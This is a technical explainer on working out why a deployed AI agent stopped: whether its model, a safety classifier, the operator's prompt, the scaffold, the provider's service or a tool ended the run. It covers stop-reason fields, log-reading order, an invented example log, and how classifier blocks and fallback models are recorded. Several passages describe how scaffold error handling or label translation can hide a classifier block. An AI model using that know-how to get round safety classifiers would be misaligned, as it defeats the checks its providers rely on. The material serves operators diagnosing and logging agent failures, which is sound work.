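# Attributing an AI agent's halt to the model, a safety classifier, the scaffold or infrastructure

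## What can stop a deployed agent, and what it means to attribute the stop

An AI agent combines a language model, which on its own only produces text, with a program that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, querying a database, and sending messages. This program is the scaffold, which many papers call the harness. It sends the model a request, carries out the actions specified in the reply, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. The company or developer that deploys the agent is its operator.

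A halt is the end of an agent's run before its assigned task is complete, whatever the cause. To attribute a halt is to establish which part of the system stopped the run. This is difficult because halts caused by very different parts can look the same to the user, who may see only an unfinished task, sometimes with a short apology.

### The agent loop and its exits

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle step by step. It documents a software kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, and other scaffolds commonly run a similar cycle. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a code repository.

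The scaffold first assembles the model's input, or context. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on the agent's role and what it may not do. Descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and the record of the run so far follow. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at one time. Every command and output stays in the context from one cycle to the next, so one long test log can use up thousands of tokens.

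The system prompt may forbid the work, in which case the model usually ends the run by declining, since an instruction cannot stop anything by itself. The context may also outgrow the model's context window. Some scaffolds then stop the run, while others use compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary to free space.

Next the scaffold sends the request to the provider, the company whose servers run the model. The provider's service can reject the request before the model produces any output because the operator's account has sent too many requests in a short time (a rate limit) or used up its allowance, or because the servers are overloaded. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from building one scaffold, Joshi (2026) notes that all three can return the same status code, although an overload calls for a wait of seconds,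 a rate limit for about a minute, and a used-up allowance for a stop until it resets. The service may also pass the request or the reply through a safety classifier, a system separate from the agent's model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. The classifier can block a reply partway through, when it may already contain instructions for the scaffold to carry out.

If nothing intervenes, the model finishes its reply, which may be plain text or may contain a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example to run the test suite or open a file. In Anthropic's kit, a reply without a tool call ends the loop. This matters for attribution because a finished report, a model refusal (a generated reply declining the task) and a promise to continue all end the run in the same way.

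Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, audited 400 attempts by the model Kimi K2.7 under each of four scaffolds on ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows. They looked for replies in which the model said in its reasoning that it would take an action but produced neither a tool call nor any visible text. Such replies occurred in 40.5 per cent of attempts under the scaffold Pi CLI, in 6.75 per cent under OpenAI's Codex CLI, and in none under the other two. In all but one case, the records link no later reply to them. Because the model was the same throughout, how often it stops this way depends at least partly on the scaffold.

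When the model calls a tool, the scaffold decides whether to permit the call, runs the tool and adds the output to the context. The tool can crash, return an error or run past its timeout. These failures need not end the run, because the scaffold ordinarily gives the model the error text as the tool's result. The scaffold then applies its own termination rules. Joshi's scaffold stops after about 100 cycles, while Anthropic's has no limit on cycles or spending unless the developer sets one. (Both sources count "turns", but Anthropic uses the word for one cycle and Joshi uses it for everything between the user's message and the moment the scaffold hands control back.) A hook, which is custom code that runs at a fixed point in the loop, can also end the run. Someone outside the run can cancel it too. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another agent framework, lists a client disconnecting,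 a timeout and a Stop button as occasions for cancelling.

Zhang and colleagues put the division of labour into two formulas. Let $g$ be the task goal, $o_{\le t}$ the observations up to step $t$, and $\mu_t$ whatever the scaffold has kept in memory. Then the context and the model's output are

$$c_t = \mathrm{Context}_h(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M_m(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

The scaffold $h$ computes $c_t$. The model $m$ only draws an output $y_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on $c_t$, and the scaffold determines which proposals to execute, whether to retry and when to stop. So even a halt in the model's own words depends on $c_t$, much of which other components supplied.

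### Terminating layer and causal layer

A layer is any component that can halt the agent: the model, the safety classifier, the operator's system prompt, the scaffold with its termination rules, the context window, the provider's service with its rate limits, and the tools. The terminating layer is the one that ended the run. A causal layer is one that, if changed, would have let the run continue. Each halt has one terminating layer but can have several causal layers, and the terminating layer is not necessarily the one that should be repaired.

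Suppose the tool that fetches a repository times out. The scaffold passes the error to the model, which writes "I can't access the repository" and makes no further tool call, so the loop ends. The model is the terminating layer because its reply ended the run, and the tool is a causal layer because the model would have had a repository to read if the tool had worked. Someone who looks only at the last log entry sees the model's message and may well classify the halt as a refusal. Permissions produce the same pattern in ordinary use. According to Anthropic, when the kit denies a tool, Claude receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

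Real bug reports include less obvious cases. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 well-discussed issues from four open-source projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the agent-building frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. They found 255 bugs (8.4 per cent of the issues) that appear only when the model behaves in a particular way and the scaffold handles that behaviour in a particular way.

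In one Codex case, the agent had edited several files of a Java project when the scaffold compacted the conversation into a summary that left out the edits. The agent then behaved as if it had just begun, drew up a new plan and waited for the user. The model ended the run in the sense that it handed control back, but it did so based on a context from which the scaffold had dropped the relevant facts. No error message appeared.

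In another Codex case, a shell command timed out and the scaffold killed the command's main process. A child process kept running and held the output channels open, so the scaffold waited indefinitely for the output to end. This is a hang, which becomes a halt when the user presses Stop. The terminating layer is then the user, who did not cause the hang.

### Changing one layer

To test whether a layer is the causal layer, an investigator changes only that layer and checks whether the run continues past the point where it halted. A model's output can vary between identical runs, so a single continuation is weak evidence, and in practice the test has to be repeated.

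In this test, "continues" means only that the agent keeps working, whether or not it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with the term "valid completion", meaning a run that ends normally and returns a result that can be scored, correct or not. Kimi K2.7 under Codex CLI reached valid completion in all 400 of its ClawMark attempts but scored about 12 out of 100. If an agent continues after an investigator repairs a tool, the tool meets the test for having caused the stop, even if the agent's final answer is wrong.

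Two layers can both pass because a halt often needs several conditions at once, and removing any one of them prevents it. In the repository example, the run would have continued if the tool had been faster. It would also have continued if the scaffold had retried the call after a timeout, even with the tool just as slow.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified under two scaffold configurations, both with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. In the control configuration, the scaffold kept the full conversation in view and stopped the run when it no longer fit. In the second, the scaffold shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With the second configuration, total model turns rose from 3,280 to 6,517, and complete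 solutions rose from 43 to 72.

Lewis also left the scaffold in its control configuration and gave the model 262,144 tokens. No run on these tasks then ended at the context limit, and the model solved 102 of them. Both layers therefore pass, since changing the scaffold or enlarging the window alone lets the work continue. With the larger window, the scaffold change made almost no difference (101 tasks solved with it, 102 without), as one should expect if the halt requires both the small window and the control scaffold.

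The comparison between scaffolds is cleaner. Lewis ran the window sizes in successive campaigns, so other things may have changed between them, and the changed configuration combined several rules, of which shortening was only one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that most of the benefit of managing the context comes from preventing overflow failures, which supports the reading that shortening accounted for much of the effect. None of these totals can establish whether a given run among the 169 halted for this reason.

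The reverse can also happen and is easier to miss. Suppose the agent's credentials for the repository have expired and the system prompt also forbids reading it. The run still halts if someone renews only the credentials or deletes only the instruction. Each layer therefore fails the test, although either alone is enough to stop the run. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the only way to expose it is to change both layers together.

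Some researchers assign a single cause to each failed run, even when several contributed. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out laboratory experiments, attributes each failure to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. If two causes are present, it picks the earlier one that would have been enough on its own. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead picks the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, which need not be the first. Compiling statistics with one label per run requires a rule of this kind. A single label is less useful to someone who has to get an agent running again, because the two rules can disagree about the same run, and either one leaves out a second repair that might be easier.

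The test is also loose, because almost any layer will pass it if the change is drastic enough. Many runs would continue past their halts if the scaffold answered every refusal with an order to continue, or if the model were replaced with one that never declines anything, but it would be odd to conclude that the scaffold and the model had caused all those halts. A finding should therefore name the change as well as the layer. Reporting that "the run continued once the scaffold retried calls that had timed out" is more useful than reporting only that "the scaffold was a causal layer", because another person can check the first claim and a developer can act on it.

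### Owners and repairs

Attribution matters because the layers belong to different people, who can do different things about a halt.

| Layer | Who can change it | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer; the operator can only choose another | Further training, or a different model |
| Safety classifier | Usually the provider | Adjust the classifier, or retry the blocked request on another model (a fallback) |
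| System prompt | The operator | Reword or remove the instruction |
| Scaffold's termination rules | The scaffold's developer; often the operator, through settings | Raise a limit, add a retry |
| Context window | The provider or whoever hosts the model sets its size; the scaffold controls what fills it | A larger window, or better compaction |
| Provider's service | The provider; the operator, through its account | Wait, or obtain a higher limit |
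| Tool | Whoever maintains the tool | Fix the fault, or allow more time |

Attributing a halt to the wrong component sends the repair to someone who cannot make it. An operator who mistakes a timeout for a refusal will reword the system prompt while the tool keeps timing out. Even people who can read the whole discussion often fail to agree on who should make the repair. In 168 of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues collected, users had proposed a change to the scaffold or complained about it; developers merged such a change in 62, blamed the model in 39, and in 116 took part without settling where the repair belonged. One Codex user reported an agent that announced it was continuing when its turn had silently ended. Another user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and the developer answered that little could be done short of training the model better. A notice would not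 have kept the first user's run going, but another scaffold change might have. Joshi lists the option of prompting the model again, up to three times, when it announces work without making a tool call. Better training might also have kept the run going, so the repair may have been possible in either the scaffold or the model.

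## Finding which layer ended the run from its logs

Logs can usually show which layer ended a run. They are weaker evidence about which layers caused the halt, because they don't show what would have happened if a layer had acted differently. The relevant log entries are stop signals, which are recorded values that give the reason a generation or run ended. These come from the process that runs the scaffold (and its network connection), the scaffold itself, the provider's service, and the text the model generated.

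A stop signal applies only to the work of the component that recorded it. For example, a provider's stop reason shows why one generation ended, but a run may contain dozens of generations, most of which end because the model has called a tool. The stop reason can help explain why the run halted only if it belongs to the last generation and nothing outside the model ended the run afterwards.

### Stop signals and what they establish

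Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for the stop-reason field in every successful response from the company's API. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* has a similar field with a longer list, and AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine values for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. OpenAI splits the same information across several fields: the response's status, the details of an incomplete response, an error object, and the type of each piece of content.

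A request that fails outright has no stop reason, but it does produce an HTTP status code, the number a web server uses to report a request's outcome. Codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request or the account, those in the 500s indicate a problem on the server, and 200 means success. Scaffolds add their own exit statuses. The table includes those of Anthropic's kit, Strands Agents and Qoder, another kit for building agents. Its rows are ordered from the outermost component to the innermost.

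| Recorded by | Stop signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | No final record, or a nonzero exit code | The process ended with an error or before it finished its log | Whether it crashed, somebody killed it, or it exited in good order after reaching a limit |
| Scaffold | `error_max_turns` (Anthropic, Qoder); `limitTurns` (Strands Agents) | The scaffold ended the run at its limit on cycles | Why the run needed so many cycles |
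| Scaffold | `error_max_budget_usd` (Anthropic); `limitTotalTokens` (Strands Agents) | The scaffold ended the run at its limit on spending or tokens | What used up the allowance |
| Scaffold | `cancelled`, `interrupt` (Strands Agents) | Someone or some code cancelled the run, or the scaffold stopped to wait for human input | Who cancelled it, and why |
| Scaffold | `error_during_execution` (Anthropic, Qoder) | Something failed while the loop was running | Which component failed |
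| Scaffold | `success` (Anthropic, Qoder) | The loop ended without an error | Whether the task was complete |
| Provider, HTTP status | 400 | The service rejected the request as invalid | Whether the scaffold built it wrongly or its content failed a check |
| Provider, HTTP status | 401, 403 | The service rejected the credentials, the network address or the location | Whether a key had expired or a setting was wrong |
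| Provider, HTTP status | 429 | The account had reached some limit | Which limit, and whether waiting would help |
| Provider, HTTP status | 500, 503 | The provider's servers had a fault or too much traffic | Whether a retry would have worked |
| Provider, response | `end_turn` (Anthropic, AWS); `STOP` (Google Cloud); status `completed` (OpenAI) | The generation ended normally | Whether the model had finished, declined, promised to continue or returned nothing |
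| Provider, response | `tool_use` (Anthropic, AWS) | The model called a tool | Whether the tool ran, and why no further request followed |
| Provider, response | `max_tokens` (Anthropic, AWS); `max_output_tokens` (OpenAI); `MAX_TOKENS` (Google Cloud) | The reply reached its length limit | Whether the cut fell inside a tool call |
| Provider, response | `model_context_window_exceeded` (Anthropic, AWS) | The context window was full | What filled it |
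| Provider, response | `pause_turn` (Anthropic) | Tools that run on the provider's servers reached their limit, by default ten iterations per request | Whether the scaffold sent the reply back to continue |
| Provider, response | `refusal` (Anthropic); `content_filter` (OpenAI); `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` or a `blockReason` (Google Cloud); `content_filtered`, `guardrail_intervened` (AWS) | A safety classifier or another filter intervened | Often, what triggered it |
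| Provider, response | A content item of type `refusal` (OpenAI) | The model declined in its own output | Whether an instruction led it to decline |
| Provider, response | `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` (Google Cloud); `malformed_tool_use` (AWS) | The model's tool call was unusable | Whether the tool's description contributed |

The word "refusal" refers to different layers at different companies. At Anthropic, the stop reason `refusal` means that a safety classifier intervened. A model refusal is ordinary text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains, so it has no stop reason of its own. At OpenAI, an item of type `refusal` contains the model's own refusal, and `content_filter` means that a filter intervened. Descriptions of these values can also mislead. The documentation of Anthropic's kit describes `refusal` as the model declining the request, whereas Strands Agents defines it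 as a classifier intervening. Anyone who pools logs from several providers should therefore go by each value's technical definition.

Identifying why a request failed can require both the HTTP status code and the accompanying error code. OpenAI uses status 429 for at least five conditions: too many requests in a short time, an exhausted prepaid balance, an organisation's spending limit, a project's spending limit, and a usage limit that OpenAI assigns. The specific error code distinguishes these conditions, but the broader error type can be `insufficient_quota` for several of them.

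A 400 error from Anthropic is also ambiguous. The service returns it when a scaffold bug leaves out a required tool result, or when the input fails validation, including copyright checks.

Google's `STOP` covers both a natural end and a stop sequence, a string the developer has chosen to end generation. Google's list of finish reasons has none for an ordinary tool call, so the investigator has to look for the call in the reply's content.

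### The reading order

An investigator should check the process and the network first, then the scaffold's exit status, then the provider's last response, and finally the generated text. This order runs from the outermost layer to the innermost because an outer layer can end a run at any moment without changing the inner layers' records. For example, if a process runs out of memory between two cycles, the last response in the log looks ordinary. An investigator who starts with the text may find a plausible explanation there and stop looking.

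The investigator has to decide whether each layer ended the run itself or passed on a stop from a layer further in. The terminating layer is the outermost one that ended the run itself.

The main evidence about the process is whether the scaffold wrote a final record. If it did not, the process may have crashed or the machine may have shut down, and the relevant evidence is in the logs of the operating system or hosting service. Anthropic's kit emits a message when its host is exiting. A run can also fail before any model call. One way of starting the kit produces a timeout error if its subprocess has not initialised within a set time, 60 seconds by default according to Anthropic.

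The exit code adds little if there is a final record. Anthropic's kit exits with a nonzero code after any error result in a single-shot run, so a program that checks only the exit code can't distinguish reaching a turn limit from a crash.

Sometimes the cause of a halt lies in another run. Inspect is a framework for testing models and agents from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that, by default, the first run to fail with an error fails the whole evaluation. Runs still in progress may then stop without any cause in their own records. The same can happen to subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of its task. In Anthropic's kit, their spending counts towards the parent's budget. When the total reaches the cap, the kit stops any subagents still running in the background, and the reason will not be in their own logs.

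If the scaffold's exit status records a limit or a cancellation, it is enough to identify which layer ended the run. A status of `success` means that the loop ended normally, so the investigator has to check the inner layers too. The same is true of `error_during_execution`, which Qoder defines as covering execution, model, service, authentication and tool failures. In that case, the errors attached to the result are more informative than the status.

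The HTTP status is the first field to check in the provider's records, because a failed request has no stop reason. The relevant record is the last attempt. A reader can easily mistake the last successful response for it and miss the failed request that followed, particularly if the log stores responses and errors in different files.

The model's generated text can show which layer ended the run only if everything else in the logs indicates a normal end. Even then, the operator's instructions may have helped cause the halt.

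The inner layers' logs are worth reading even after an outer layer is found to have ended the run, because one of the inner layers may be the causal layer. Anthropic warns that continuing a conversation after a `refusal`, without removing or rephrasing the part that triggered it, leads to further refusals. A scaffold that keeps sending the same conversation could therefore use up its turn limit on blocked requests. The turn limit would be the terminating layer, but raising it would only lead to more blocked requests.

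### How signals get lost

A correct signal can disappear or change its meaning between the component that produced it and the log that someone later reads.

The final record in Anthropic's agent SDK includes a subtype, which is the scaffold's exit status, and a stop reason, which is copied from the model's last response. When a run reaches its turn limit, the subtype is `error_max_turns`, but Anthropic notes that the stop reason may be `end_turn` or `tool_use`, depending on what the model was doing. A dashboard that keeps only the stop reason would count some of these halts as normal completions. Strands Agents avoids the problem by using one field with separate values for the provider's cap on a reply (`maxTokens`) and the scaffold's limits (`limitTotalTokens`, `limitTurns`).

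In an earlier edition of the kit's documentation, a stop reason of `null` meant that no response had arrived from the API, for example because an error occurred before the first request. In the current edition, Anthropic says that the kit also writes `null` after a session crash, which may come after many successful responses, and that the cost fields may then read zero. A null stop reason and a cost of zero therefore don't prove that the model never ran.

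Anthropic warns that error rates will not reveal its classifier blocks, because a blocked request returns status 200. If the request was part of a batch (a set of requests submitted together), its result even has the type `succeeded`. The operator therefore has to count the stop reason separately.

Software that supports several providers usually translates their stop reasons into a common vocabulary. Inspect renames Anthropic's `refusal` to `content_filter`, so a search of its logs for the stop reason "refusal" will miss these blocks. An optional Inspect setting turns them into errors whose text begins with "Model refusal", even though a classifier produced the block. Without that setting, an agent that does not retry stops, and its run typically scores zero, which UK AISI describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task.

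Other translations discard information. LangChain4j, a framework for building applications on language models, has five values in its *Enum Class FinishReason*: a normal end, the length limit, a tool call, content filtering and "other". It has no separate value for a full context window, a paused turn or a malformed tool call.

Error handling in the scaffold can completely hide a classifier's block. Programmers often wrap a call in code that catches any error and continues. If a scaffold written this way runs in the same process as Inspect, it will catch the error that Inspect raises for a block, and the run will continue. This can't happen with a scaffold in Inspect's sandbox, because Inspect fails the run however the scaffold handles the error. A block can also appear as a different error. Some tool servers request generated text from Inspect, and when a classifier blocks that generation,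 the server receives a protocol error. If the server passes the error on, the block will look like a broken tool in the agent's log.

When a provider streams a reply, sending it as a series of events while the model produces it, it is safest for the scaffold to keep every event, because the reason for a halt may appear in only one of them. Anthropic's stop reason is `null` in the opening event and gets its value only in an event near the end. A scaffold that records only the opening event would store `null` for every generation, and if the connection breaks before the later event arrives, the scaffold never receives a stop reason. Google sends the reason for blocking a prompt only in the first event, so a scaffold that keeps only the last one loses it.

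Providers also add finish reasons faster than client libraries are updated to recognize them. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-3.6-flash returns HTTP 200 with no final text*, a user described long research requests that combined web search with reading web pages. Each returned status 200 but no answer. Some ended with the finish reason `TOO_MANY_TOOL_CALLS`, which Google's Python library could flag as invalid. Others contained no candidate reply and no finish reason. The first outcome is credible because Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists that value for cases where the system stops execution after the model calls too many tools in a row. The user's report is the only evidence for the second.

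Two posts on OpenAI's forum describe replies that reached their length limit. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user set a limit of 200 tokens and received a truncated answer that was marked complete, with no details. In *Responses API* (2026), the status and the reason were correct, but the model had used all its tokens on reasoning, so the response contained no message and the user saw a blank. These are single reports, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. In either case, comparing the number of output tokens with the limit in the request would help to reveal the truncation, regardless of the status field.

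The last kind of loss comes from the scaffold's loop. A short example in Anthropic's documentation runs tools when the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns every other response as final. This is adequate for an illustration, but a scaffold that copied it would end the run at a `pause_turn`, where it only needs to send the reply back, and would return a truncated or blocked reply as if it were the answer.

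### What the log must contain beforehand

Most of this evidence cannot be recovered afterwards, so the operator has to decide in advance what to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for investigating incidents in which agents cause harm. It sorts causes into system factors (such as training, the system prompt and the scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools and outside information) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). It then matches each kind of record to the causes it is relevant to. Records of outside information, for instance, are relevant to contextual factors, while the model's reasoning, responses and actions can be relevant to all three.

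Their main recommendation for logging is to store the inputs and outputs of every component separately, including filters and the scaffold's parsing code, with timestamps and identifiers. The model's transcript alone is not enough. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent normally looks up a user's order history, but rate limits sometimes block the lookup and the agent gives generic advice instead. An investigator without a record of the failed lookup could easily blame the model.

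Ezell and colleagues propose the framework and illustrate it with one published security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could not fully determine the scaffold's part in that case because its design is not public. They write about harm, and a halt may harm nobody, but an investigator needs largely the same records. The following list adapts theirs to halts and combines it with what the providers' documentation makes available.

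- The exact request as the scaffold sent it, with the full context, the tool descriptions and the settings. Compaction and shortening change the context from one cycle to the next, so nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the conversation that the user saw.
- The model that the scaffold requested and the model that served the reply. They differ when a fallback takes over. Google returns the model version with each response, and Inspect records both names.
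- The identifiers of the request and the response, with the time and time zone. OpenAI asks for the time, the model, the error code and the request's data and headers when an operator reports a persistent rate-limit problem.
- Every attempt, including those that failed. OpenAI's official libraries wait and retry some errors by themselves, so a scaffold that logs only the final outcome may record one slow call where there were several failures.
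- All the raw stop fields, next to any translated label. In OpenAI's example of a cancelled response, both the error and the incomplete details are empty, and only the status field contains the cancellation.
- The versions of the scaffold and its client libraries, and the limits in force for that run. Without the version, nobody can be sure what a `null` meant. Without the limits, nobody can check whether the run had reached one.
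- Each tool's result, with its start and end times, any error code, and the part of the output that the model received. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages.
- Compaction events. Anthropic's kit marks each one in its stream of messages.

Keeping complete logs is risky because they contain personal and confidential material. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full records for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and putting redacted versions in reports. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. An operator with such an agreement should assume that its own logs will be the only ones.

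### Testing the labels with synthetic stop records

An operator can find many of these faults before a real halt occurs by feeding the scaffold synthetic stop records. This means replacing the provider with a small program that returns prepared responses, and then checking how the scaffold's log labels each one. The documented values supply most of the cases:

- a response with the status 200 and the stop reason `refusal`, which the log should attribute to the classifier;
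- a normal `end_turn` whose text declines the task, which it should not attribute to the classifier;
- a tool call that `max_tokens` cuts in half;
- two 429 errors, one for a rate limit and one for an exhausted balance;
- a stream that breaks off before the stop reason arrives;
- a response with no candidate and no reason;
- a stop reason that does not exist.

A careless translation may record the nonexistent value as normal completion, so the log should label it as unknown and preserve the original string. Qoder similarly advises that programs using its result types always have a branch to record any they do not recognise, since later versions may add more.

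The scaffold's limits need a test too. Anthropic's kit counts the final text-only reply as a cycle, so a scripted run with three rounds of tool calls and a final reply needs a limit of four. With a limit of three, the run should end in `error_max_turns`, and the log should show both that status and the copied stop reason.

These tests check only whether the scaffold translates a signal correctly. They would not catch a provider sending the wrong signal, which was the complaint about GPT-5 and its length limit. The operator should repeat the tests after every update to the scaffold or a client library.

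### From raw records to the terminating layer

The following log is invented, but its signals match the documented behaviour of Anthropic's kit. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a repository. After almost six minutes, the user's screen shows "The package server is not responding. I will try the mirror", and nothing more happens.

| Time | Recorded by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Scaffold | Run starts; limit of 5 cycles; no spending limit |
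| 14:02:16 | Provider | Request 1: HTTP 200, `tool_use` (run the tests) |
| 14:02:41 | Tool | 3 failures; a package is missing |
| 14:02:49 | Provider | Request 2: HTTP 200, `tool_use` (read two files) |
| 14:02:50 | Tool | Contents of both files |
| 14:02:51 | Provider | Request 3, first attempt: HTTP 429, rate limit |
| 14:03:20 | Provider | Request 3, second attempt: HTTP 200, `tool_use` (install the package) |
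| 14:05:20 | Tool | Timeout after 120 seconds |
| 14:05:27 | Provider | Request 4: HTTP 200, `tool_use` (install the package) |
| 14:07:27 | Tool | Timeout after 120 seconds |
| 14:07:35 | Provider | Request 5: HTTP 200, `tool_use` (install from the mirror), with the text that the user saw |
| 14:07:52 | Tool | Package installed |
| 14:07:52 | Scaffold | Result `error_max_turns`; 5 cycles; stop reason `tool_use` |
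| 14:07:53 | Process | Exit code 1 |

The process ended because the run had ended. The scaffold had written a complete final record one second earlier, and the exit code of 1 doesn't imply a crash, because the kit exits with a nonzero code after any error result in a single-shot run. The network was working, since the last request succeeded.

The scaffold ended the run because it reached its turn limit, as its status, `error_max_turns`, shows. The rest of the log is consistent with this, since five requests produced tool calls and the limit was five. The failed first attempt at request 3 does not count toward the limit because it produced no output.

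The provider's records rule out the other explanations. No response contains a `refusal`, and the rate limit delayed the run by about half a minute without ending it. The last stop reason was `tool_use`, which means the model had called a tool to continue its work. Its message about the mirror came with a tool call that ran and succeeded 17 seconds later, although on the user's screen the message looks like a promise the model did not keep.

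Someone with less of the log could reach a different verdict. They might conclude from the text alone that the model gave up, or from the stop reason alone that a tool never returned. A monitor that counts errors would show only the 429.

The turn limit was presumably also a cause of the halt, since the scaffold would have sent a sixth request if the limit had been higher. The package server may be another, because its two timeouts took up two of the five cycles. If the first installation had worked, the agent could have used those two cycles to repair the code, but the log cannot show whether they would have been enough.

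## Telling a safety classifier's block from the model's own refusal

A classifier's block and the model's own refusal can look alike to the user, but they need different fixes. Anthropic documents its classifiers' blocks in enough detail for an investigator to trace one from start to finish.

### What a classifier does and what it leaves

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during an interaction. They guard several Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.

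If a classifier flags a request before generation begins, the response has no content and an output count of zero tokens. If it flags a reply that is already streaming, the reply breaks off, and the log holds whatever had arrived by then. A tool call cut off this way is not valid JSON, the format in which scaffolds read tool calls. A scaffold that tries to run it may record a parsing error, and the reader of the log may then blame the scaffold.

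The flagged text can come from sources other than the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. An agent typically reads far more from its tools than from its user, so a web page it fetched ten cycles into a harmless task can trigger a block.

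In both cases the response has the stop reason `refusal` and a `stop_details` object with a category and a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories and a null value.

| Category | What the classifier flagged | Billed if the block precedes any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Possible cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | No |
| `bio` | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
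| `frontier_llm` | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | A request that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Another area of the usage policy | No |
| null | Nothing that fits a named category | No |

The category gives the policy area but not the passage that triggered the classifier, so the investigator has to find that passage in the context. The explanation is of little use to a program because Anthropic changes its wording.

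A `reasoning_extraction` block often originates with something the operator wrote. Anthropic's examples include an instruction in the system prompt to fill in a scratchpad before answering, and a tool input field for the model's reasoning. The user may have asked for nothing unusual. The classifier produced the block, but the operator's wording helped cause it, and the operator can change that wording.

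### What a model refusal leaves

Anthropic's reference documentation, as noted earlier, treats a model refusal as ordinary text. Its stop reason is therefore an ordinary one such as `end_turn`.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on the day it released the model, distinguishes classifier blocks from model refusals but says that both return the stop reason `refusal`. If that is right, the stop reason can't be used to tell them apart.

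The reference documentation is probably the better guide because it is more recent and consistently attributes `refusal` to classifiers. The June guide is also out of date on related points. It lists three categories where there are now five, and it warns that `stop_details` can be null, whereas the current documentation says the object is present on every refusal but its fields may be null. However, neither account includes a test, and the API may have behaved differently in June.

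On either account, a `refusal` with a named category came from a classifier, and a complete reply that declines the task and ends in `end_turn` came from the model. The operator's instructions may still have led the model to write that reply.

The doubtful case is a `refusal` with a null category. It is probably a classifier block, because Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value for blocks outside the named categories. But a block leaves either no text or text that is cut off, so a complete, polite explanation of why the model will not help would support the June account. An investigator who finds such an explanation should record the layer as uncertain and send the request's identifier to Anthropic.

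### Following a request through a fallback

A fallback can keep a blocked run going, but a different model then does the work. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps and in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models that support it. If a user turns it off, a block pauses the conversation instead, and in a long unattended run that pause is easy to mistake for a hang. On the API, fallback happens only if the developer requests it.

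Suppose a developer runs an agent on Fable 5 and names an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the fallback. A block before any output then goes through these steps:

1. The API starts to process the request for Fable 5, and a classifier flags it.
2. The API runs the same request on Opus 4.8.
3. Opus 4.8 answers, and the API returns a single response with the stop reason `end_turn`. Its model field contains Opus 4.8, and `stop_details` is null.
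4. The first item in the response's content is a fallback block, a marker that names both models and the category that triggered the switch.
5. The per-attempt usage record, `usage.iterations`, has an entry of type `message` for Fable 5 and one of type `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8.

This sequence starts only when a classifier intervenes. If Fable 5 is overloaded, or the account has reached its rate limit for that model, the API returns the error unchanged. A fallback block is therefore good evidence that a classifier intervened, even though the stop reason looks the same as on any other turn.

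If the classifier acts partway through a reply, the record depends on whether the developer asked for streaming. With streaming, the partial output stays, a fallback block marks the boundary, and Opus 4.8 continues from the text before that boundary. Opus 4.8 doesn't receive Fable 5's unfinished tool calls or reasoning, so it may repeat or omit a step. Without streaming, the API drops the partial output, and the response looks as if the classifier had acted before Fable 5 produced any. The only sign that Fable 5 had begun to answer is then the output tokens on its entry in the usage record.

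#### Sticky routing

After a fallback, the API records which model served the conversation. For about an hour, it can send later requests in that conversation straight to that model, provided they also allow fallback. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It is meant to avoid paying on every turn for an attempt that a classifier would predictably block.

When sticky routing sends a turn to Opus 4.8, the turn has no fallback block because no model declined on that turn. Bricken and colleagues recommend the usage record as the reliable check. For such a turn, it contains a `fallback_message` entry and no `message` entry for Fable 5.

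A fallback to another model can mislead someone who reads only the end of a log. Suppose a classifier blocks Fable 5 at 10:00, Opus 4.8 takes over, and at 10:20 the agent writes that it cannot find the bug and stops. The last turn has the stop reason `end_turn` and no trace of a classifier. Opus 4.8 gave up, and Fable 5 might have continued, but the developer requested Fable 5 and may conclude that it was the model that gave up. A replay can test whether the earlier block helped cause the halt, but nobody will think to run one without noticing that Opus 4.8 served the last turn.

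The table compares the main outcomes when the developer has named one fallback model.

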